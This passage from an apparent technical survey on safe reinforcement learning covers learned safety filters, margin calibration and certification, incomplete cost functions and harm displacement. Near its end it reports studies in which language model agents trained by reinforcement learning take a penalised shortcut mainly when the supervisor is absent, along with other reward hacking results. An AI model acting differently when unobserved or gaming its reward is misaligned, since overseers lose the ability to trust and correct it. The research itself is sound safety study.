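The controller that used these values averaged a return of 493 out of 500 with an ordinary neural network. But the network met both barrier conditions in only 48% of sampled states, and when a filter based on it protected a random policy, the average return was 9. Good task performance is therefore weak evidence that a learned value function will work as a barrier. The best version met the conditions in almost all sampled states, yet some episodes still ended in a violation. Tan and colleagues point out that checking samples gives statistical evidence of validity but doesn't prove it.

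### Why calibrated margins failed on trained policies

The robot's margin worked because it matched the model's error exactly. In practice, engineers estimate the margin from data. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron, 2026) investigates whether such a margin still holds after reinforcement learning has changed the policy.

Their filter uses a Koopman model, which describes the state $x$ with a long list of features $z = \psi(x)$, chosen so that the next features are approximately a linear function of the current features and the action:

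$$z_{t+1} \approx A z_t + B u_t.$$

Because the barrier condition is linear in the action, the closest allowed action is quick to compute. The margin was set to cover 95% of the errors in the barrier's predicted value, measured while running a data-collection policy. On new episodes of the same policy, it covered 94% to 96% of errors. On policies trained by reinforcement learning to fly simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors), median coverage was between 31% and 80%, depending on the task, and coverage for the worst policy was 3%.

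The cause was that the actions in the data varied too little independently of the state. The collection policy was an already trained policy with a little random noise added, and only about 3% of the variation in its actions was independent of the state. If a policy always adds thrust when the drone sinks, the data rarely include a sinking drone that gets less thrust. A regression can then attribute part of the thrust's effect to the sinking and still make correct predictions for that policy. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were wrong by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last estimate has the wrong sign, so the model predicts that more thrust from that motor pushes the drone down.

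This is a serious problem for a filter, whose purpose is to choose actions the policy didn't propose. A filter using this model to stop a fall might reduce thrust on a motor that should be speeding up.

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron then collected new data with much more action noise (a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.02 to 0.05). The motor errors on the three-dimensional quadrotor shrank to between −25% and +12%. This table gives the share of steps on which the margin covered the model's error, for the median and the worst policy on each task. Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated robots that run under a speed limit.

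| Task | Little noise, median | Little noise, worst | More noise, median | More noise, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, hovering | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
| Quadrotor 2D, following a path | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
| Quadrotor 3D, hovering | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| Quadrotor 3D, following a path | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 0% | 53% | 2% |

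More varied data solved most of the problem for the quadrotors, except with policies that pushed the motors to their limits. It helped the running robots less, probably because the model's features don't capture contact with the ground well.

Recalibrating the margin alone was a poor substitute for retraining the model on new data. The researchers kept the faulty model and widened the margin until it covered 95% of the errors on the new policy's own episodes. The margins had to grow by a factor of 5 to 13 because the model was badly wrong about the new policy's actions, and a wider margin allows for errors without correcting them. If the delivery robot's margin grew fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.25, its speed limit would be $v \le h - 2.5$. The robot can't reverse faster than 0.5 meters per second, so it couldn't meet this condition anywhere within 2.5 meters of a person.

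When no action satisfies the filter's condition, the filter must still output one. This filter uses slack, which means it outputs the action that violates the condition least. To identify this risk before training, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron compute an authority ratio, which is the amount an action can change the barrier in one step divided by the margin. They treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. After recalibration, the ratio for the quadrotors' altitude limits was 0.71 on one task and 1.9 on the other.

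For the running robots, they also adjusted the margin throughout training, raising it after each error that exceeded it and lowering it slightly after each error that didn't. Without this adjustment, Walker broke the speed limit on 31.9% of steps instead of 2.4%, and HalfCheetah on 72.3% instead of almost none. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a related update to decide when a filter should switch to a backup policy. This filter had fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Both updates control how often errors occur in the long run, but they don't guarantee safety in any particular episode.

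### Why errors matter only near the boundary

Coverage of 31% doesn't mean that 69% of steps are unsafe. When the robot is three meters from the nearest person, an error of 5 centimeters makes no difference. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron make this precise with the surplus $s$, the amount by which the predicted barrier value exceeds the filter's requirement. If $r$ is the real barrier value minus the predicted one, the barrier condition fails exactly when

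$$r < -(\rho + s).$$

Suppose the robot stands still at $h = 1$ with a margin of 0.05. The model predicts that $h$ will stay at 1, and the filter requires at least 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, which leaves a surplus of 0.05. The prediction can therefore be too high by 0.10 before the true $h$ falls below 0.9 and the condition fails. If the robot drives as fast as the filter allows, the surplus is zero and only the margin protects against prediction error.

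A step counts as near active if the surplus is smaller than the margin. The results are for policies trained through the filter, using the models learned from more varied data. Coverage here counts only errors that make an action look safer than it is.

| Task | Near-active steps | Coverage on those steps | Steps on which the condition failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, following a path | 2.8% | 96% | 0.10% |
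| Walker | 68.7% | 97% | 1.91% |
| HalfCheetah | 99.0% | 95% | 4.81% |

Coverage is about the same in all three rows, but the condition failed 48 times as often on HalfCheetah as on the quadrotor. HalfCheetah is rewarded for running fast, so its policy stays at the speed limit, as an optimized policy usually does when reward and safety conflict. Over 1,000 steps, a failure rate of 4.81% means about 48 failures. A failure isn't always a violation, because $h$ can fall faster than allowed and stay positive, but a policy at the boundary has little room for this. It needs an accurate prediction at almost every step, which 95% coverage doesn't provide.

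### Exploitation or unfamiliar data

Most of the evidence suggests that coverage dropped because the optimized policies had moved away from the data used to fit the model, though the drop could also be a sign of exploitation. The main coverage figures count errors in both directions, and a policy gains nothing from errors that make a safe action look dangerous. Coverage also fell steadily with distance from the collection policy's actions (a rank correlation of −0.90 on one quadrotor task and −0.80 on another). When Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron fitted a model to data from one of the distant policies, its margin covered 96% of the errors on that policy's other episodes.

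A filter can also miss its target success rate on a policy that was never optimized against it. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, would finish its task without falling. A filter switched to a careful backup policy whenever the predicted chance of success fell below 99%. The main policy had trained without the filter, so it couldn't have learned to exploit it. With disturbances as strong as those in the network's training data, the robot succeeded in 97.2% of trials with the filter and 90.8% without it. With stronger disturbances, it succeeded in 91.0% of trials with the filter. Fontanari and colleagues suspect that the main policy visited states unlike those in the training data. The 1.8-point shortfall from 99% under the weaker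 disturbances could also be chance, since the results of the 11 repetitions had a standard deviation of 4.2 points.

The running robots are the most likely case of exploitation. Policies trained through the filter broke the speed limit far more often with a fixed margin than with an adjusted one, and they also earned more reward (3,095 against 2,540 on Walker, and 3,219 against 2,710 on HalfCheetah). This would be expected if training had exploited the filter's errors. But a filter with too small a margin lets any fast policy through, whether or not training has steered the policy toward those errors.

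To test whether the learned model's errors come from policies exploiting the filter or from unfamiliar data, researchers could train one group of policies through the learned filter and another through an equally strict filter with an accurate model. Both groups would have to act at similar distances from the collection data and from the boundary. The researchers would then apply the learned model to both groups and count only the errors that made an action look safer than it was. If those errors were more common in the first group, training had exploited the filter; if they were equally common, the cause was unfamiliar data.

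Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron did something close to this on the CartPole and quadrotor tasks. They kept the trained policies but replaced the filter's learned model with the simulator's physics, whose errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. If the policies had depended on the learned model's errors, violations should have dropped, but the results were nearly the same. The one clear exception was a quadrotor 5% lighter than in training, which was unsafe in 26% of episodes with the learned model and 4% with the simulator's physics. This is fairly good evidence against exploitation on those tasks, but the test used the improved learned models, and there were hardly any violations to remove under normal conditions. They didn't report the same test for the running robots.

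### Action aliasing and reliance on the filter

A filter also changes what the policy learns. When the delivery robot is 1.5 meters from a person, the filter reduces proposed speeds of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 to 1.0. The robot then does the same thing and earns the same reward in each case, so training doesn't favor 1.1 over 1.5. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

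The effect of aliasing depends on where engineers put the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic has to learn from experience that several actions lead to the same result, and it usually smooths over the flat region. If the filter is the last layer of the policy, training computes gradients through it. Changing the proposed speed then doesn't change the output, so that part of the gradient is exactly zero. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more damage in the second case, but that with suitable corrections this design could match or outperform the first.

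Aliasing can stop learning even when the filter is in the environment. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron found that 4 of 10 CartPole runs never learned the task, with returns between 8 and 32 instead of about 136. In one of these runs, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action. The critic's predictions differed by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run, so they gave the policy almost no indication of which actions were better.

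They solved this by subtracting a penalty for corrections from the reward:

$$w\,\Big\|\frac{u^{\text{proposed}} - u^{\text{safe}}}{\Delta}\Big\|^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is half the width of the action range. For the delivery robot, $\Delta$ is 1, so at $w = 0.3$ a proposed speed of 1.5 that the filter cuts to 1.0 costs 0.075, while a proposed speed of 1.1 costs 0.003. The policy again has a reason to propose speeds closer to the allowed one. With this penalty, all four stalled runs recovered, with returns of 134 to 137 and no violations. A weight of 1 was too strong for one of them, which recovered only partially.

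Aliasing also helps explain why policies come to rely on filters. If unsafe proposals are not penalized, the policy never needs to learn which actions are safe. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, the source of the penalty on corrections, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained simulated quadrotors to follow a figure-eight path. The path went slightly outside the permitted flight area, so the reward drew the quadrotors toward the boundary. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the average return was 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it. With a weight of 10, it was 210.7 with or without the filter.

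Even the policies trained with strong penalties violated the constraints once the filter was removed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter after training. Policies trained without a filter earned less reward when the researchers added one afterward (200.2 instead of 222.1 with no penalty for violations).

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains policies to work without the filter, partly because the filter requires computation at every step. Policies trained with the filter alone did much worse when it was removed. When training also rewarded the policy for satisfying the barrier condition, a real humanoid robot could avoid obstacles and climb stairs without the filter.

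Relying on the filter isn't dangerous while the filter is right, but if a policy constantly proposes unsafe actions, any mistake by the filter can cause a violation. A policy that rarely needs correction provides a second layer of protection. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's quadrotor policies came close to this when trained with the correction penalty. With the filter switched off, at most 2.1% of episodes per task were unsafe on average, but on the two CartPole tasks the figures were 15% and 30%.

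### What a perfect filter guarantees

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that safety filters need not reduce what an agent can achieve, even though the stalled runs seem to support the common objection that they do so by restricting exploration. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if it keeps the agent in the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever.

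The core of the proof is that the best return with a perfect filter equals that of the best safe policy. A policy that proposes only safe actions behaves the same with or without the filter, so the best return with the filter is at least as high. It can't be higher, because only safe actions reach the environment, whatever the policy proposes. Training through the filter therefore loses no achievable safe return.

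This is consistent with the results on aliasing. The theorem describes what an algorithm reaches if it converges, and the stalled runs did not converge.

Learned filters lack the first property because they sometimes let an unsafe action through. If such an action leads to more reward than any safe one, the policy with the highest return in the filtered environment uses it, and a training algorithm that finds the best policy will learn to do the same. A learned filter can also lack the second property and block safe actions, which reduces reward. The theorem also assumes that the filter doesn't change over time, so it doesn't cover margins that adjust during training. *Turning Safety into Competence*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), extends the result to games between two robots, but it also assumes perfect filters, while its experiments use a learned one.

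Oh and colleagues' experiments show how much the first property matters. The researchers trained a simulated car on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with two filters that both used a learned value function and a learned backup policy. One filter allowed an action if the learned value said it was safe. The car had some violations with this filter, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary agent. The other filter simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car reached a known safe state. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs per task, and on one task its policies also earned a higher return than those trained with the first filter.

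The second filter tested each action before allowing it, so it didn't need an accurate value function. However, it needed an accurate simulator and a state known to be safe. Stopping was safe for this car, but it wouldn't be for a drone in flight or a car on a highway.

### Certifying the policy and filter together

Where no such test is available for single actions, engineers can still test the complete system. A margin with 95% coverage per step guarantees almost nothing over a whole episode. If the chances of a miss at each step are added up, keeping the total below 5% over 1,000 steps requires a miss rate of 0.005% per step, and calibrating a margin to that rate takes about 20,000 samples. The samples would also have to come from the policy in use, whose behavior depends on the margin.

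Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron avoid this by freezing the policy and counting unsafe episodes. They fix a list of candidate margins in advance, from 8 times the original margin down to zero, and test each in turn on 300 fresh episodes. A margin passes if at most 8 episodes are unsafe. They stop at the first failure and certify the last margin that passed. The procedure has at most a 5% chance of certifying a margin whose true rate of unsafe episodes is above 5%.

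This holds however bad the learned model is. The procedure also avoids the selection effect that makes the best of many noisy candidates look better than it is. It can certify a margin that is too risky only if the first such margin on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5% regardless of the list's length.

Of 80 policies trained through the filter, 68 received a certificate, and none of these was unsafe more than 4.0% of the time in a further 200 episodes each. The other 12 were PPO policies on the quadrotor tasks. Most of them had true unsafe rates of about 3% or 7%, too close to 5% to distinguish from it with 300 episodes.

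Most of the SAC policies passed with no margin. On the running robots, however, certification sharply reduced returns. With Walker's original margin, 80% of episodes were unsafe. The certified margins reduced this to 0.1%, but the return fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because the robot moved slowly.

The order of the list also caused a failure on CartPole. The first margin, 8 times the original, made the barrier conditions impossible to satisfy together, so every policy failed the first test and the procedure never reached the smaller margins. With a second list that began at the original margin, the procedure certified all 20 policies. Because the researchers chose this list after seeing the first one fail, the chance of a wrong certificate doubles to 10%.

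A certificate also covers only the constraints that have a barrier. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, the filter protected limits such as a minimum altitude, and the SAC policies never violated them under normal conditions. But they exceeded other limits, including those on speed, in 6.3% of steps when hovering and 12.6% when following a path, about as often as policies with no filter. Adding a Lagrange multiplier for all the constraints reduced both figures to zero.

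A certificate also does not carry over to different conditions. When the three-dimensional quadrotor was 5% heavier than in training, it broke the altitude limit in every episode, even when the filter used the exact model of the original quadrotor. Its motors could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, and the extra weight used up half of that.

In one navigation task, the filter failed even though conditions had not changed. A simulated robot had to run along a corridor without crossing the walls, and it could move away from a wall only by turning and then pushing forward. The filter predicted only one step ahead, so by the time it predicted a collision, no single action could prevent it. The SAC policies trained with the filter were unsafe in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for SAC-Lagrangian, which had no filter. None of the five policies passed at any margin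 up to 8 times the original, because a larger margin required a bigger correction than the robot could make in one step.

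## Harm that the cost function does not measure

A cost function is incomplete if it depends on only some of the things the designers care about. The delivery robot's half-meter counter, for example, could register every near miss correctly and still add no cost for a blocked wheelchair ramp. The quadrotor filter had the same kind of gap, which no better model or wider margin could close, because its barrier covered altitude but not speed. In a classifier error, by contrast, the cost covers a harm but misses some cases of it.

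Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules, but drives fast through puddles and splashes people on the sidewalk. They argue that designers can't anticipate every such effect, and that many are discovered only after deployment.

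### Side effects and displacement

Harm that the cost function doesn't measure can be a side effect, which occurs with or without the constraint. It can also result from displacement, in which the constraint itself shifts harm to states that the cost function doesn't cover.

Researchers can tell side effects from displacement by training an agent twice on the same reward, once with the constraint and once without, and comparing the unmeasured harm. The harm is a side effect if it is the same in both cases, but if it is higher with the constraint, the difference is displacement.

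Suppose the delivery robot works in a hospital with two corridors. A camera in the east corridor counts near misses. The west corridor is slower, has more people and has no camera. These are invented figures per shift:

| Corridor | Parcels (reward) | Measured near misses | Actual near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| West | 36 | 0 | 9 |

Without a constraint, the robot uses the east corridor and has 5 near misses, all of them measured. A limit of zero on measured cost bars it from that corridor. With a Lagrange multiplier of $\lambda$, the east corridor scores $40 - 5\lambda$ and the west corridor scores 36, so the robot switches to the west once $\lambda$ passes 0.8. Its measured cost falls to zero, but its near misses rise to 9, none of them measured. With a limit of 2, the robot makes 40% of its trips through the east corridor, delivers 37.6 parcels and has 7.4 near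 misses, which is still more than it has without a constraint.

If the robot's motor also wakes three patients per shift whichever corridor the robot uses, that harm is a side effect, because the constraint doesn't change it.

A constraint can reduce total harm even if it displaces some of it. If the west corridor had only 3 near misses per shift, the constraint would displace 3 and remove 5. The comparison should therefore include total harm as well as unmeasured harm. It should also account for how much work the agent does, because a constrained robot often delivers less. Its unmeasured harm per shift can then fall while its unmeasured harm per parcel rises.

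Displacement is a case of exploitation as defined earlier, with the unconstrained agent as the comparison policy. The error in the cost is 0 for the unconstrained robot and 9 for the constrained one.

### Why optimization neglects what the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the best-known formal argument that incomplete objectives cause harm. It describes the state of the world, $s$, by $L$ attributes that people value, such as prompt deliveries, quiet and safety. More of each attribute is always better, but limited resources restrict the possible states to those with $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ strictly increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The agent's objective depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and strictly increases with each of those. The agent keeps changing the state to increase this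 objective until it reaches the highest achievable value.

If the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value there. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes. That would improve its score, so the state couldn't have been final.

One example is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally. None of the four values can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If each starts at 5, the total is 20. If the system then maximizes only revenue plus engagement, these two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

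This first result leaves open how bad the outcome is, because the lowest value of an omitted attribute might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more assumptions to show that the loss can exceed any bound. A large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first assumption holds if each attribute has diminishing returns and some technical conditions are met.

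The argument predicts unmeasured harm, but it doesn't by itself predict displacement. If its assumptions hold both with and without a constraint, the omitted attributes end up at their lowest values in both cases, so adding the constraint makes no difference to them. In the hospital, a central assumption fails until the constraint is in force. Without the constraint, the robot gains nothing by endangering people in the west corridor, because that corridor is slower. The constraint changes this by penalizing near misses in the east corridor.

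A more recent model does predict displacement. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work. The agent is driven partly by its score and partly by priorities it has absorbed from its designers. If the score accounts for a share $\alpha$ of its motivation, the weight on quality $i$ is

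$$\alpha r_i + (1-\alpha) w_i \;\text{ if measured}, \qquad (1-\alpha) w_i \;\text{ if not},$$

where $w_i$ is how much the designers value the quality and $r_i$ is how much the score rewards it.

Consider an example with three equally valued qualities, where $\alpha = 0.5$, every $w_i$ and $r_i$ equals 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of effort is proportional to the squares of the weights. If the score measures only the first quality, the agent spends 67% of its effort on that and 17% on each of the others. If the designers also measure the second quality, the split becomes 44%, 44% and 11%, so effort on the unmeasured third quality falls by a third. The sum of the three qualities still rises slightly, from 1.63 to 1.67 (the maximum is 1.73), so the extra measurement is worthwhile even though it draws effort away from the third quality.

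Wang and Huang write that fixes for reward hacking tend to lead to new gaming on unmonitored dimensions, but they leave testing this to future work. They also concede that the effect is weaker when qualities are correlated. For example, a robot that slows down to avoid near misses is probably also quieter.

They consider the objection that a single overall judgment of the agent's behavior could cover everything, and reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This reply is unconvincing. A cost is incomplete when it omits a harm, however many numbers it consists of, and a single number can depend on every harm. In the example, an agent scored on the sum of all three qualities would divide its effort correctly.

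### Observed and hidden scores in gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small grid-based tasks that test for failures of this kind. Each task has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance score that reflects what the designers want. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step.

In the side effects task, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, and the agent can't move it back out. The hidden score deducts 10 points for this, or 5 if the box ends up against a wall. In the absent supervisor task, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only in those episodes. The hidden score deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there.

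Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow. Both earned high observed rewards, pushed the box without regard to whether they could move it back, and took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. This was expected because neither algorithm could learn about the hidden deductions.

In the absent supervisor task, the remaining harm is a side effect rather than displacement, even though it occurs only where nobody penalizes it. With no penalty, the best policy would take the shortcut in every episode. The penalty removes the harm from supervised episodes and leaves the unsupervised half unchanged.

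Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these tasks to text and gave them to language models, with prompts that left out the goals and rewards. These are average scores before any training on the tasks:

| Model | Absent supervisor, observed | Absent supervisor, hidden | Box task, observed | Box task, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 28.5 |
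| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 41.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | 42.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 32.3 | 22.8 |

In the box task, observed and hidden scores differ by 6.4 to 9.5 points. The largest possible deduction is 10, so the models left the box stuck in most episodes.

The gaps in the absent supervisor task are close to 15 points. A model that always takes the shortcut would produce this gap, because the hidden score includes an extra 30-point deduction in half of the episodes. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so these scores suggest that the models ignored the supervisor rather than exploited its absence.

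Reinforcement learning seems to have changed this for the largest model Çağatan and Zhao trained. They used the observed reward to train versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the absent supervisor task, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed score of about 25 points and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, though its training had not fully converged. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower for the larger model, but it is 15 points for both models in these rounded figures.

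The same gap probably reflects different behavior in the larger model. A model that always takes the shortcut can't average more than 35 observed points, because the visible penalty averages 15. The larger model scored about 40, so it must have avoided the tile in many of the supervised episodes while crossing it in the others, which is the behavior the task was designed to detect.

Before training, all these models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reinforcement learning produced the gap. This is correct but incomplete. A model that rarely makes progress has few chances to cause unmeasured harm, so growing competence explains part of the change.

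They also tried finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history and a bonus for randomness. None of these solved the problem, which they attribute to a failure to explore. However, an agent that had tried every route would still take the shortcut in unsupervised episodes, because the shortcut earns more observed reward there and that reward doesn't include the penalty.

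A model can also score well on the hidden measure by accident. In a task about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on that measure because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) translates the gridworlds into everyday computer tasks. In one, an agent that overwrites a database schema in a single step gains 2 visible points for speed but loses 10 hidden points for irreversible data loss.

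### Direct evidence of displacement

There is almost no direct evidence that constraints displace harm in trained agents. The gridworld studies compare observed and hidden scores, but they don't train the same agent with and without a constraint. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. That comparison varied the training, so it doesn't show what a constraint would do either.

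Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's quadrotor experiment comes closer to a proper test. Policies trained with the filter broke the limits it did not protect about as often as policies trained without it, so this harm was a side effect. Flying faster may not have made it easier to stay above the minimum altitude. If it didn't, the filter created no incentive to shift harm from one limit to the other.

Displacement should be most likely where an agent has a close substitute for the penalized behavior, such as taking a second corridor. A benchmark that uses the same cost signal for training and evaluation can't detect displacement.

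### Harms that depend on whole trajectories

Some harms are hard to include in a cost even when people recognize them, because a cost usually scores each step separately and adds up the results. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, study a heating system whose designer doesn't know that one room holds servers. The agent is rewarded for keeping every room close to 21.75°C, but the server room should not stay above 21°C for more than one time step in a row.

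Suppose the cost function assigns $x$ to each hot step in that room. Four hot steps then total $4x$ whether they are consecutive or hours apart. Consecutive steps count as severe harm and steps hours apart count as none, but no choice of $x$ or limit on the total can separate the two patterns. Adding a count of consecutive hot steps to the agent's state would solve this, but it would make the planning problem larger and require the designer to know about the harm in advance.

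Low, Kumar and Sanner instead label whole trajectories as having no harm, mild harm or severe harm. They train a classifier to predict the label, using a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step. The constraint requires at least 95% of trajectories to be free of harm. In the heating task and a navigation task, agents trained only on the reward caused harm almost every time. The researchers' main method nearly always met the target in navigation and found a safe policy in most heating runs. These tests measured actual harm, so the policies were not merely satisfying the classifier.

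The method needs a known model of how the environment responds to actions. A version without one never met the target in navigation and failed to converge in the heating task. The method also needs many labels. The classifier was about 99% accurate after training on nearly 200,000 trajectories, which would take a person about 1,700 hours to label at 30 seconds each. The simulator could label them with a known rule instead.

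TraCeS, which Low and colleagues developed later, needs far fewer labels. On eight simulated robot tasks, it used about 2,700 to 5,800 trajectories on average, each labeled only as acceptable or not. A network estimates the probability that the trajectory still satisfies the constraint after each step, and the cost of a step is the drop in the logarithm of that probability. A step that lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30 costs 1.10, while one that lowers it to 0.89 costs 0.01. If at least 90% of trajectories must be acceptable, the limit on the total cost is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105.

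TraCeS assumes that a violation can't be undone, so it doesn't suit harms that the agent can repair, such as briefly blocking a ramp. The labels in the main tests came from a known per-step cost and a threshold, so they can't show whether TraCeS would detect a harm that the designers had overlooked. In a small additional study, a person labeled 100 trajectories per training run by whether a simulated robot fell, and TraCeS had a higher rate of acceptable trajectories than the two methods it was compared with.

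Labels on trajectories work well for harms that people can recognize afterward but can't easily write down, but they don't help if the labeler can't see the harm. For example, someone who reviews footage only from the hospital's east corridor would approve every trip through the west corridor, including harmful ones.

### Impact penalties and their baselines

Another approach is to penalize large or irreversible changes in general, so that designers don't have to list every harm. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalize actions that change what the agent could achieve later. They replace the reward with

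$$R(s,a) - \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most future reward the agent could earn on an auxiliary goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the box task, suppose the only auxiliary goal is to return the box to its starting place. The goal is worth 10 if the agent does nothing, 9 if the agent makes a push it can undo, and 0 if it pushes the box into the corner. The penalty is then $\beta$ for the reversible push and $10\beta$ for the irreversible one.

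Turner and colleagues tested this in SafeLife, a game in which an agent can destroy fragile green patterns without affecting its reward. They used a single auxiliary goal, the output of a neural network that had learned to compress views of the game into one number. The network's training did not indicate that the green patterns mattered. In the task with the most unpredictable changes, the penalized agent caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary PPO agent and earned 111% as much reward. In another task, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

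These experiments compare unmeasured harm with and without a penalty. In all four tasks the harm was lower with the penalty, whereas displacement would have made it higher. But the penalty applied to impact broadly, not to one particular hazard, so the results provide little evidence about constraints like the one on the east corridor.

The result also depends on which state the penalty uses as the baseline for measuring change. If it uses the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause. This baseline worked fairly well in the SafeLife tasks where little changed by itself, but when new cells kept appearing at random, the agent usually earned no reward.

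A baseline in which the agent never acts avoids that problem but, as Leike and colleagues point out, fails when inaction has an undesirable outcome. The agent may then avoid its task, or complete it and then undo the result. A delivery robot could hand over a parcel, collect the reward and take the parcel back, because the customer would have had no parcel if the robot had done nothing.

Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the incentive to take the parcel back later. But under their formula, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. A robot rolling toward a crowd would receive no penalty for failing to brake, and might receive one for braking.

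Impact penalties also do not measure harms that have no lasting effect. A near miss in the west corridor frightens someone but may not change what the robot can do afterward, so the penalty could be close to zero.

### Audits outside the cost

The most direct safeguard is to measure some harms that play no part in training. In the hospital, observers could watch both corridors during a random sample of shifts, with the constraint on and with it off. If the unconstrained robot is too dangerous, the same comparison could be run in a simulator.

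Such audits need large samples when the harm is rare. Suppose a constraint raises the share of shifts with an injury that the cost function does not measure from 1% to 2%. Auditors would need about 2,300 shifts with the constraint and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level. Near misses and other warning signs are more frequent, so comparing them takes fewer shifts.

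Auditors also have to decide what to measure. Wang and Huang propose listing the qualities that matter and ranking them by the ratio of the weight the agent gives each one to its value to the designers. The ranking can show which measured qualities the score rewards too much or too little. But in their model, the ratio is $1-\alpha$ for every unmeasured quality, so auditors can't use the ranking to decide which unmeasured harm to check first. Auditors looking for displacement would do better to start with the alternatives that become attractive when the constraint is in force, such as other routes or times of day.

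*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports on reward hacking state the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed. When an agent has moved harm to somewhere the cost function does not measure, auditors should also check whether closing the loophole has moved it again. For example, adding a camera to the west corridor might send the robot through a ward.

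An audit is useful only if its findings lead to changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates to an incomplete objective can guarantee improvement if each update covers the attributes that currently matter most, the agent doesn't waste resources, and the agent changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates. Saisubramanian and colleagues caution that redesigning a reward can introduce new risks, so the system needs thorough evaluation before it returns to service. The same applies to redesigning a cost. Once a harm found by the audit is added to the cost, training starts to optimize against the measurement of that harm, so the next audit needs a separate way to measure it.

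## Discounting, episode limits and sampling in cost constraints

A policy can break the intended constraint even when the cost function covers every harm the designers care about, because of how the algorithm adds up cost over time. Most algorithms give later costs less weight, stop counting when an episode ends, and check for a cost only at fixed moments, so some violations count for little or nothing.

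### Converting a violation rate into a discounted limit

Designers usually think in rates, such as near misses on at most 10% of steps, but the limit in a CMDP applies to a discounted sum. If a policy incurs a cost of 1 on a share $\rho$ of its steps, spread evenly over the episode, its expected discounted cost is

$$\rho \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t \;\approx\; \frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

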